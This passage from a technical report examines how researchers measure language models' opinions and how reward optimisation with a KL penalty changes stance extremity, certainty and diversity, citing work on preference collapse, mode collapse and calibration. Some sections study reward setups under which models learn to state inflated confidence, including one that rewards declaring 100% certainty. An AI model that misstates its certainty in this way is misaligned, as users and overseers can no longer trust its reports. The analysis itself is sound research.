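Uniform answers also don't fully explain why semantic entropy wasn't a useful signal of error in this test. Sorting the answers by entailment produced several clusters for more than 90% of the questions, but semantic entropy still scored only about 0.51.

The number of clusters also depends on temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. In another test on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers formed a single cluster fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. The model had the same knowledge in both cases, so a researcher who reads agreement as confidence would mistake the effect of temperature for a difference in the model's confidence.

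On a factual question, a researcher can check whether the answers a model repeats more often are also more often correct. Unless they are, agreement among the answers shows only that the model is predictable. On a value question, the researcher needs to ask the model separately how certain it is and report that alongside the entropy of its answers.

### Confident wording read as a strong stance

"Strongly agree" can reflect how extreme a person's position is or how certain they are of it. A resident who strongly agrees that the city should charge an entry fee may want a high fee with no exemptions, or may want a modest fee and be sure of it. Both answers score +2 on a five-point scale. Some respondents also choose "strongly" because the issue matters to them.

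The ambiguity affects human surveys too, but it causes an extra problem when a language model scores the answers. Post-trained models often write assertively, so a scorer that responds to tone will rate their positions as stronger than they are, as GPT-5.4 may have done in *Stance Drift*.

A researcher can test a scorer by writing the same positions in two tones.

| | Tentative wording | Certain wording |
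|---|---|---|
| Mild position | "A small rush-hour fee is perhaps worth a trial." | "A small rush-hour fee is clearly worth a trial." |
| Strong position | "Perhaps every driver should pay £50 a day, with no exemptions." | "Clearly every driver should pay £50 a day, with no exemptions." |

A sound scorer gives the two sentences in each row the same stance score, because they differ only in how certain they sound. Suppose instead that the mild position averages 1.0 with tentative wording and 1.8 with certain wording, while the strong position averages 1.4 and 2.0. Certain wording then raises the score by 0.7 on average, and a strong position raises it by only 0.3, so the scorer mostly measures how certain the wording is. Testing many such pairs, on both sides of several issues, would show whether the fault is general.

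Better questions also help separate position from certainty. A researcher can offer a model no fee, £5, £15 and £50, and then ask how sure it is of its choice, instead of asking how strongly it agrees with "a fee". The amount records the model's position, and the second question records its certainty. This works less well for propositions without natural degrees, such as whether a country should abolish its monarchy. For these, the instructions can define "strongly" as support without exceptions and tell the model to give its certainty separately.

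### A forced choice read as conviction

Some tests require a model to pick a side. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), Röttger and colleagues reviewed studies that used the Political Compass Test and found that most forced the model to choose one of the test's four options. When they removed this requirement, the models' answers changed substantially. The answers also changed depending on how the prompt enforced the choice, how it phrased the propositions, and whether the models could reply in open-ended text. The models in that study are now old, but the flaw is in the test and can affect newer models too.

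The answer format alone can raise measured extremity. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 60 are at 0, 20 at +1 and 20 at -1, so extremity is 0.4. If the researcher removes the neutral option and the 60 neutral answers split between +1 and -1, extremity rises to 1.0 even though the model has not changed.

Repeating a question until a model gives a valid answer can have a similar effect. In *Do LLMs Exhibit Human-like Response Biases?* (2024), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues asked each model a question until it had given 50 valid multiple-choice answers. This suited their purpose of comparing two versions of a question, and they report how many attempts each model needed. They left out GPT-4 because it so rarely gave a valid answer. But if another researcher used the procedure to measure opinion, a model that declined nine times out of ten and otherwise answered "yes" would appear to support the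 proposition every time.

The comparison covered 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models from OpenAI and the Llama 2 family. Some pairs differed in ways known to influence people, such as the order of the options, an invitation to agree or the lack of a middle option. Other pairs differed only in typing errors or scrambled letters, which do not usually affect people's answers. No model's answers shifted as people's do for all the meaningful changes, and every model's answers shifted significantly for some of the harmless ones. The preference-trained Llama 2 models' answers shifted less than those of their base versions for many of the meaningful changes, but more for the harmless ones.

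The exception was removing the middle option. When a survey leaves it out, people tend to choose the mild options beside it rather than the ends of the scale. Most of the preference-trained models showed this effect more strongly than the Llama 2 base models. So if a survey without a middle option finds that such a model mildly supports one side of most issues, the missing option may partly explain the result.

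The effect of option order is easy to test. Suppose a model picks the first option 70% of the time, regardless of content. It will seem to support the fee in 70% of its answers when "agree" comes first and in 30% when "disagree" comes first. Averaging the two orders gives 50%, which removes the false lean but makes the model look evenly divided on the fee. The 40-point difference shows that the model is responding to the order of the options. Reporting both the average and the difference prevents both misreadings.

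Framing can have an effect of similar size. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when the question described it as already in force, but only about 34% of the time when the question described the same trade-off as a new proposal. A study that used only one version would have found a clear majority for or against, depending on the version. The chatbots' advice on recipes and home heating showed no such bias, so a check on everyday questions wouldn't have revealed the bias on policy.

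A model that holds a position should keep it when the options change order, when a neutral answer is available and when it can reply in its own words. A sceptical reader can ask what share of the answers kept the same position under each change, and how often the model declined to answer.

### Token probabilities read as population shares

A model's token probabilities look like survey results because they are percentages that add up to 100. Santurkar and colleagues used them this way in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a benchmark based on multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They took the probability that a model gave to each option's letter, rescaled the probabilities to add up to 100%, and compared them with the shares of Americans who chose each option. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a post-trained model of that period,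 assigned more than 99% probability to approval of Joe Biden.

This shows a severe loss of variety across repeated answers. The 99% figure is the chance that a particular letter comes next after a particular prompt. A researcher could easily confuse it with how sure the model is of its own view, or with the model's estimate of public opinion, which would wrongly suggest that the model "believes" 99% of Americans approved of Biden.

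Suppose 60% of residents support the entry fee, and a model assigns 97% probability to "A", the letter for support. It outputs 58% when the researcher asks what share of residents support the fee, and 65% when they ask how sure it is that the fee is right. Treating the 97% as a forecast of the survey makes the model seem wrong by 37 points, although its estimate of residents' support is off by only two. But if the researcher samples the model's answers to simulate residents, the 97% is the relevant figure, because nearly every simulated resident will support the fee.

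Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found this kind of gap in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They compared token probabilities, sequences of simulated answers and percentages that the model stated directly, and concluded that models are better at describing a group's opinions than at simulating them.

A model may also contain information about public opinion that its token probabilities do not reflect. In *What Do Large Language Models Know About Opinions?* (2026), Jahanparast, Hong and Chang examined models' internal activity, the numbers a network computes before it answers, for questions about 22 demographic groups. Estimates based on this activity matched human answers 52 to 66% better than the models' next-token outputs. The information emerged in the middle layers, and the researchers traced the discrepancy to the final step, which converts internal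 activity into token probabilities. When they altered internal features associated with particular groups, the models' answers moved closer to or further from those groups' opinions.

A narrow set of token probabilities is weak evidence that a model lacks information about minority views. But information that stays inside the network doesn't help someone who reads only the model's answers. The improvement from probing may also overstate what the model would reveal unaided, because researchers normally train probes on examples of the human answers they want to predict.

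Rescaling can mislead as well. If a chat model gives 2% to "A", 1% to "B" and the remaining 97% to words that begin a refusal or an explanation, rescaling turns this into 67% for "A" and 33% for "B". Only 3% of the original probability is behind what looks like a divided public. Researchers should report how much probability the options had before rescaling, and check the result against complete written answers. They should also ask the model for its estimate of public opinion in a separate prompt.

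### A minimum record for each question

Four numbers per question are enough to catch most of these mistakes: mean absolute stance (stance extremity), average lean, certainty from a separate question, and stance entropy. The table gives an invented record for the entry fee. It is based on the residents and the uniform model described at the start, with figures added for certainty and missing answers.

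| | Residents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Scored answers at -2, -1, 0, +1, +2 | 0, 45, 0, 55, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100, 0 |
| Refusals or "don't know" | 8 | 12 |
| Mean absolute stance | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average lean | +0.10 | +1.00 |
| Average certainty, asked separately | 70% | 60% |
| Stance entropy | 0.99 bits | 0 bits |

The model's answers are as strong as the residents' but less certain and far more uniform. Readers would probably conclude that the model was more extreme if a study published only the average lean, and might conclude that it was more confident if the study published only the entropy.

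The certainty question should come after the stance and use the same wording for every model, because the preceding text can change the result. It should also specify whether the model is rating its certainty that a factual claim is true, that most residents support the fee, or that the fee is the right policy.

Researchers cannot tell from the four numbers whether a question was biased or whether the scorer labelled tone instead of position. They therefore also need to record the exact prompt, the order of the options, the temperature, the number of attempts, and how the scorer's labels compare with human ones. If they use several wordings or orders, each needs its own row, because pooling them could make a reaction to the format look like a variety of opinion.

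Many published studies report less than this, but readers can often work out some of what is missing. They can calculate extremity, lean and entropy from the number of answers at each stance, but not certainty. A reader who has only the average lean can't calculate the other three.

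## How reward optimisation acts on position, certainty and diversity

Training against a reward can make a model's answers more extreme, more certain or more uniform. Which of these changes occur, if any, depends on which answers earn the most reward and how common those answers were before training. This can be shown exactly for a reward with a KL penalty, if training reaches the optimum.

### The optimum of reward with a KL penalty

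For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of answer *y* under the starting model and r(y) its reward. Training looks for the distribution *p* that maximises

β × Σ p(y) r(y) - Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/p₀(y)).

The first term is the average reward multiplied by the optimisation pressure, and the second is the KL penalty. The best distribution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

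pᵦ(y) = p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ p₀(y) exp(β r(y)).

To prove this, combine the two terms into one sum, Σ p(y) ln(p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) / p(y)). The product p₀(y) exp(β r(y)) equals Z × pᵦ(y), so the sum equals ln Z - KL(p ‖ pᵦ). Z does not depend on *p*. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective reaches its maximum, ln Z, when p = pᵦ.

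*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof with the whole objective divided by β. Papers that multiply the penalty by β write the formula with exp(r/β) instead, so a penalty weight of 0.1 corresponds to an optimisation pressure of 10. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) recounts that physicists know the formula as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists derived it in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

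Z cancels when we compare two answers, *a* and *b*:

pᵦ(a)/pᵦ(b) = p₀(a)/p₀(b) × exp(β × (r(a) - r(b))).

The change in how common one answer is relative to another depends only on the product of β and the gap between their rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the scale of the rewards. When the product is 2, the better-rewarded answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as common relative to the other.

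### Which averages change

Let *f* be any number that a researcher can assign to an answer, such as its stance score. When β increases slightly, ln pᵦ(y) changes at the rate r(y) - r̄, where r̄ is the current average reward. Answers with above-average reward become more common and the others become rarer. Adding up the effect on *f* gives

rate of change of average f = Σ pᵦ(y) f(y) (r(y) - r̄) = Cov(f, r).

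The covariance is positive if answers with a higher *f* tend to earn more reward, negative if they tend to earn less, and zero if *f* and reward have no linear relationship.

If *f* is the absolute stance score, its average is stance extremity, which rises only while more extreme answers get more reward. The same rule applies to average lean if *f* is the signed score. If *f* is the certainty expressed in an answer, average certainty rises only while more certain answers get more reward.

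On factual questions, *f* can also be the model's stated certainty minus its correctness (1 or 0), which averages to the signed gap. The gap increases if reward covaries more with certainty than with correctness. For example, rewarding an assured tone will increase overconfidence if the tone is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

The covariance between stance and reward depends on the current distribution, so it can change during training. Suppose half of a model's answers support the entry fee and half oppose it. Every supporting answer gets a reward of 0.5, while half of the opposing answers get 0 and half get 1. Both sides average 0.5, so the covariance is zero at first. But at β = 2, the optimum opposes the fee in 61% of answers, because the best opposing answers gain more probability than the worst ones lose. Comparing each side's average reward before training would miss this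 shift. The result depends more on each side's best-scoring answers as the optimisation pressure increases.

### When entropy falls and when it can rise first

Entropy needs a separate calculation because it depends on the probabilities themselves, which change with β. It is the average of -ln pᵦ, and its rate of change is -Cov(r, ln pᵦ). Substituting ln pᵦ = ln p₀ + βr - ln Z gives

rate of change of entropy = -Cov(r, ln p₀) - β Var(r).

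The second term is zero at β = 0 and negative after that, unless all answers earn the same reward. The first term depends on whether the reward is higher for answers that were already common. If it is, entropy falls from the start. If the reward is higher for rare answers, entropy can rise at first as they catch up with the common ones, then fall once the initially rare answers become dominant.

These formulas give stance entropy if all answers with the same stance earn the same reward. Otherwise they give the entropy of the individual texts, which mostly reflects variety in wording.

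Entropy can also fall because a model's answers improve. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that wrong answers usually vary several times as much as correct ones, so entropy falls as a model becomes more accurate, even if its correct answers are as varied as before. Suppose a question has two equally common correct answers and ten equally common wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, entropy falls from 2.19 to 1.18 nats, although the model still gives the two correct answers equally often. Questions of value have no wrong answers in this sense, but fewer off-topic replies can lower entropy in the same way, which is another reason to calculate it with and without those replies.

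### Four rewards applied to one model

Suppose a model's answers about the entry fee take the stances -2, -1, 0, +1 and +2 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Half the answers at each stance contain a hedge such as "probably". A developer then applies one of four rewards, each giving 1 to answers of the favoured kind and 0 to all others. The table shows the optimum for each reward at β = 2.

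| Answers that earn the reward | Stance extremity | Average lean | Stance entropy (nats) | Effective number of stances | Unhedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.80 | 0 | 1.47 | 4.35 | 50% |
| Neutral (0) | 0.22 | 0 | 0.68 | 1.97 | 50% |
| Mildly in favour (+1) | 0.91 | +0.56 | 1.07 | 2.93 | 50% |
| Either end (-2 or +2) | 1.47 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.32 | 50% |
| Unhedged, whatever the stance | 0.80 | 0 | 1.47 | 4.35 | 88% |

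The same optimisation pressure has very different effects depending on which answers are rewarded. Rewarding neutral answers makes the model more moderate and more uniform. Rewarding answers at both ends of the scale nearly doubles extremity but leaves entropy almost unchanged, so measuring only entropy would not reveal the change. Rewarding mild support makes the model one-sided and less varied, while extremity rises by only 0.11.

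Neutral answers have a weight of 0.4 × 7.39 = 2.96, and the other stances keep their combined weight of 0.6. Neutral answers therefore make up 2.96/3.56, or 83%, of the total.

Entropy in the fourth row is nearly unchanged because it rises and then falls as β increases. Answers at the ends of the scale are rare at first, so entropy rises as they become more common. It peaks at 1.57 nats when β is about 1.04, and is back near its starting value at β = 2. With unlimited pressure, the model would split evenly between -2 and +2, with an extremity of 2 and an entropy of 0.69 nats. A researcher who compared the model before and after light training could find that its answers had become both more extreme and more diverse.

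The reward for unhedged wording leaves stances unchanged only because hedging and stance were independent in the starting model. Suppose that 80% of the answers at the ends of the scale were unhedged, compared with 50% of the mild answers and 35% of the neutral ones. Half of all answers would still be unhedged, and the same reward would still raise that share to 88%. But extremity would rise from 0.80 to 0.98, even though the reward does not depend on stance. If a model has learned the link between extreme attitudes and certainty seen in people, a preference for assured prose would also make its positions more extreme.

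### Preference collapse

Developers usually derive rewards from comparisons between answers, so the reward gap reflects how many people preferred one answer to the other. Many reward models assume a Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers *a* to *b* is

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

The reward gap is then the logarithm of the preference odds. If 51% of raters prefer *a*, the gap is ln(51/49), or about 0.04. Substituting this gap into the ratio formula gives

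trained odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^β.

If the starting model gives both answers equally often, the optimal model gives the majority's answer 51% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 10, 88% at β = 50 and 98% at β = 100. At high β, a nearly even split among raters therefore produces nearly unanimous output, even when the reward model measures their preferences perfectly.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) call this near-disappearance of minority preferences "preference collapse" in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on rewards learned from human preferences.) They use the 51 to 49 split to describe training without a KL penalty, where the optimum is to give only the majority's answer. With the penalty, they report that a preference above 70% becomes more than 99% at β = 10. If the model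 initially gives both answers equally often, a preference of about 61% is enough.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. If 51% of raters prefer the clearer of two explanations, little is lost if the model always gives that one. But if the two answers are opposing views on the fee, the model has almost stopped expressing the view that 49% of raters preferred.

The starting model's tendencies can also outweigh the raters' preferences. Suppose 90% of its answers support the fee, but 70% of raters prefer answers that oppose it. At β = 1, only 21% of the trained model's answers oppose the fee. The share reaches 50% at β ≈ 2.6, matches the raters' 70% at β ≈ 3.6 and exceeds 99% at β = 10. On a question where the starting model is evenly split, the trained model matches the raters at β = 1, so no single value of β can reproduce raters' preferences on every question. Xiao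 and colleagues treat this influence of the starting model as the main bias of the method and show that it remains when developers replace the KL penalty with other penalties of the same family.

Their experiments give this concern some support but do not show that opinions collapse. They generated two responses to each prompt with Llama 2 7B and OPT 1.3B, two small, old models, and calculated how likely the starting model was to produce one rather than the other. These probabilities were often close to 0% or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect that response length is partly responsible, because a text's probability shrinks with every token. A long answer in favour of the fee may be far less probable than a short one against it, even if the model supports the fee in most of its answers. To compare stances, a researcher has to add up the probabilities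 of all the texts that express each stance.

To correct the bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards entropy, so that the optimum matches the raters' preferences. Used alone, this term made the smaller model produce unnatural text, because nothing kept its output close to ordinary language. A version that kept the KL penalty for improbable responses reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. But the corrected models typically had lower entropy than those from standard training, so matching preferences better does not guarantee more varied output.

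### Objectives that specify concentrated answers

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the objective itself often leads to a loss of diversity, even when training works perfectly. Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on one or a few of the possible good answers. Their argument uses the ratio formula. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.1 and the penalty weight is 0.001, then β is 1,000 and the answer with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ (more than 10⁴³) times as likely as the other, so the other would never appear in practice.

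The reward gap in the formula is zero when two solutions earn the same reward, as in mathematics problems where every correct solution earns 1. The optimum then keeps the starting ratio between them, whatever the penalty strength β. A correct solution that starts out a thousand times rarer than another therefore stays a thousand times rarer.

To overtake a common answer, a rare one needs enough extra reward to offset its lower starting probability. In one of their examples, the common answer earns 0.75 and the rare one earns 1.0 but starts out about 6.7 times less likely. The two become equally likely at β ≈ 7.6, and above that value the initially rare answer is more likely.

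*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer that the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. This result and the earlier one are both correct, since they use different definitions of collapse. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ is still possible, but someone who reads a hundred answers will almost certainly not see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description of the penalty's role, which is only to oppose the push towards a single answer that comes from maximising average reward.

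GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several penalty weights and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one number in all but one of the standard runs. That number was usually 1, which the model was more likely to output at the start.

The optimum alone does not explain this result, which the paper presents as support for the theory. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extremely lopsided, a model that never outputs 2 has gone beyond the optimum, and a run that settled on 2 moved in a direction the optimum did not favour at all.

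The objective may still help explain why nothing stopped the collapse. *How to post-train on a surrogate* shows that a model's shortfall from the optimum, in units of reward, is KL(p ‖ pᵦ)/β. Suppose the optimum gives 1 in 75% of answers and 2 in 25%. If a model always answers 1, its KL term is ln(1/0.75), or about 0.29. With a penalty weight (1/β) of 0.001, its shortfall is only about 0.0003, compared with a reward of 1 for a valid answer. Chance differences between training samples could easily outweigh such a small incentive to keep the second answer.

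The same calculation applies to minority opinions. If the optimum gives a view in 5% of answers, removing that view produces a KL term of only 0.05. Training can therefore eliminate the view and still come very close to the maximum of its objective.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a correction called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It takes the most common answer whose reward exceeds a threshold as an anchor, then sets the rewards of the other answers above the threshold so that all the answers above it are equally likely at the optimum. In the number task, many runs with MARA gave 1 and 2 almost equally often.

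They also trained a chat model on open-ended requests, and the effect on diversity depended on how it was measured. Under the two standard training methods they tested, variety in word sequences rose from 0.413 to about 0.5, while variety in embeddings fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. The average number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed (from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25). The better version of MARA raised that number to 4.62 but did not restore the variety in embeddings.

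Equal probabilities are the wrong target for opinions when a model is meant to represent a population that is not evenly split. The threshold also determines which views count as good enough to include, so it would exclude a minority view that the reward model scores poorly.

### Typicality bias and verbalized sampling

The entropy rule predicts an immediate loss of diversity when reward favours common answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human preferences have this effect because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as

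r(y) = u(y) + α ln p₀(y),

where *u* is how well the answer serves its purpose and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

pᵦ(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β u(y)).

If several answers are equally useful, the bias determines which ones the model favours. Reward optimisation raises their starting probabilities to a power above 1, which shifts probability from rare answers to common ones.

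Suppose that in the entry fee example all five stances are equally useful and αβ = 1. The optimum then squares the starting probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Entropy falls from 1.47 to 1.13 nats, and extremity falls from 0.80 to 0.46. Typicality bias makes this model more moderate because its most common answer was neutral. On a question where the starting model usually strongly disagrees, such as whether vaccines cause autism, the same bias would increase extremity.

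To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability also received a higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, both with a margin of 0.07.

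This is good evidence that raters preferred the more predictable text, but weaker evidence that predictability was the reason. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and a base model may assign a higher probability to the better-written one. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so putting 0.57 in the exponent would not give a reliable forecast. Typical wording also doesn't imply a typical opinion, since an answer can defend a minority position in familiar phrases.

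If raters do have this bias, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a reward model that estimates preferences perfectly can reproduce it, and that collecting more comparisons does not remove it. The same paper warns against assuming that every model is too uniform, because outputs can also be more varied than the target, depending on the model and the dataset.

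Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt instead of the training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. They argue that the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a particular joke, while the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that the method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as a direct request and recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity. This suggests that much of the variety is still available after post-training, even if a direct request rarely brings it out.

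The stated probabilities may contribute little to this gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all possible answers and found that the method performed about the same or worse. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% with the plain request when it could give up to 50 answers. It covered 84.3% when the request also asked for probabilities, and 68.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. For Llama 8B, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one percentage point.

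Someone who wants several views on the entry fee can use either kind of prompt. Neither changes what the model says to a user who asks for a single opinion, so a varied list is not evidence against default collapse, in which the model gives mostly one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for a particular one. The probabilities in such a list, like other percentages a model states, may also differ from how often the model gives each view.

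### How real training departs from the optimum

The formula for the optimum assumes the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. Real models use the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one topic can change answers on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that nobody computes the optimum by listing every possible answer. Developers instead use approximate methods such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples answers from the current model and adjusts it in small steps.

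Training can directly reinforce only the answers that are sampled, and an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a thousand samples. So the initial rise in entropy that the formula predicts for rare but well-rewarded answers may never happen.

Developers also often stop training early, which leaves the model closer to its starting point. A published β therefore gives only a rough idea of how far a model has moved. The measured KL divergence from the starting model is more informative, though it does not show which answers changed. Xiao and colleagues accept that early stopping reduces preference collapse, but argue that it cannot remove the bias, because training still moves the model towards a biased target.

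Reward models make errors, and optimisation magnifies them along with real preferences. Suppose raters have no preference between an answer for the fee and one against it, but the reward model has learned a 51 to 49 preference. At β = 100, a model that starts evenly split will, at the optimum, give the favoured answer 98% of the time. Chance alone can easily produce an error of this size. If two answers are equally popular, a sample of 1,000 comparisons will split 51 to 49 or wider more than half the time.

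Random errors like this push the model in different directions on different questions, while systematic errors, such as scoring confident wording higher regardless of content, push it the same way on every question. The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the model's output close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

Despite these departures, researchers can use the covariance rule to predict the effects of training before it starts. They can sample a few hundred answers per question from the starting model, score each for stance and certainty, and calculate how these scores covary with the reward model's scores. If absolute stance and reward covary positively, extremity should rise at first. If their covariance is near zero but the most common stance gets the most reward, stance entropy should fall while extremity stays about the same.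 These predictions are most reliable for light training. Under stronger optimisation, the result depends on the few answers with the highest rewards, which a sample of a few hundred may not include.

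## What human raters, reward models and graders reward

The covariance rule predicts how a given reward will change a model, but to use it we need to know what raters and reward models favour in practice. Most of the evidence is about certainty and agreement with the user. The table lists the expected direct effect of each kind of feedback and leaves out side effects.

| What earns the reward | Stance extremity | Certainty | Diversity across repeated answers |
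|---|---|---|---|
| Unhedged wording or high stated confidence | No direct effect | Rises | No direct effect |
| Confidence that matches accuracy (factual questions) | No direct effect | Moves towards accuracy | No direct effect |
| Correct answers (factual questions) | No direct effect | Guesses replace "I don't know" | Falls as wrong answers disappear |
| Agreement with the user | Moves towards the user's | Depends on what the user wants to hear | Under strong pressure, falls for each user; can rise across users |
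| Balance within each answer | Falls | No direct effect | Falls |

### Hedged, plain and emphatic wording

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested an openly available reward model from OpenAssistant with questions about countries' capitals. They introduced the answers with 30 templates that language models often produce, such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones -1.86.

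This reward discourages both emphasis and hedging. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are plain, 10% emphatic and 40% hedged, and each kind earns its average score. At β = 0.5, the optimum is 92% plain, 4% emphatic and 4% hedged. Emphatic answers become rarer, but they go from a quarter as common as hedged ones to about equally common. This shift may explain another of the paper's findings. In most of their tests, Zhou and colleagues prompted models from 2023 and earlier to comment on their certainty or explain their reasoning. The base models and those trained only on example answers hedged more often than they used emphasis, while the preference-trained models did the reverse.

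Human raters showed a much weaker bias. In the preference data behind the reward model, 5.02% of rejected texts contained a hedge, compared with 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of certainty.

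The reward model's gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements is far larger than expected from these figures. Under a Bradley-Terry model, it would mean 99.7% of raters prefer the plain version. Some of the discrepancy comes from the test, which varied only the introductory phrase. Two texts in a preference dataset also differ in content and length, so a hedge has less influence on the choice. The phrases may also have differed from the reward model's training texts, which would make its scores less reliable.

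Removing hedges makes people more likely to rely on an answer, even if no emphasis replaces them. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of a chatbot's answers to trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but looked up about 90% of the hedged answers. A researcher who counts only phrases such as "I'm certain" would therefore miss most of the change in how sure a model seems to readers.

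The lost hedges also gave some indication that an answer might be wrong. Across the nine models in the main test, 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of emphatic ones. Removing a hedge from a doubtful answer to a factual question therefore makes overconfidence worse.

### Stated confidence

Reward models can also favour responses that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took pairs of preferred and rejected responses and added a random confidence score to each response, either from 0 to 3 or from 7 to 10. They then compared two copies of the same response that differed only in this score. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy more reward, even when raters had rejected the response.

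This is cleaner evidence than the human preference data because nothing else differed between the copies. It also fits what Leng and colleagues found when they compared versions of Llama 3 8B and Tulu 2 7B from before and after preference training. They asked each version to rate its confidence in answers to everyday multiple-choice questions. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before the training and concentrated near the top afterwards.

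Leng and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model on pairs in which each response appears once with high confidence and once with low confidence. The reward model learns to score the preferred response higher when its confidence is high than when it is low, and to do the reverse for the rejected response.

The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, obtains the reward *r* for the rest, and compares it with a running average of recent rewards, *r̄*. The model then receives

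r + 2 × (r - r̄) × (s - 0.5),

where *s* is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8. If it scores one point below, stating 90% subtracts 0.8.

In tests on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both methods lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) compared with ordinary preference training. On a set of school mathematics problems, PPO-M reduced Llama's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points.

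But PPO-C does not reward an honest probability. Suppose a model estimates a 60% chance that its answer will score one point above the average and a 40% chance that it will score one point below. The expected adjustment is 0.4 × (s - 0.5), where s is the stated confidence, so the model does best by stating 100%. The same is true whenever the expected score is above the average, even slightly. PPO-C also counts an answer as "good" if the reward model scored it highly, even if the answer is incorrect.

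A proper scoring rule solves the first problem, because the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used the logarithmic rule, which gives ln *s* for a correct answer and ln(1 - *s*) for a wrong one. If the true chance is *p*, the expected reward is

p ln s + (1 - p) ln(1 - s).

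If a model is right with probability p and states confidence s, its expected logarithmic score is p ln(s) + (1 - p) ln(1 - s). The slope of this score with respect to s is p/s - (1 - p)/(1 - s), which is zero only at s = p, so the expected score is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's accuracy. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time scores an average of -0.61 if it states 70% and -0.93 if it states 95%. The expected Brier score with its sign reversed is also highest at s = p.

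During training, the model wrote an answer and then stated its confidence, and the reward trained only the stated confidence, not the answer. On trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama 3 8B fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while accuracy stayed at 63%. The chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Four other models with 3 to 9 billion parameters also improved, but their final ECE ranged from 0.026 to 0.148.

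The improvement did not carry over equally to other subjects. Without further training, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.293, on everyday multiple-choice questions. A developer who trains on trivia therefore still has to test calibration on other subjects.

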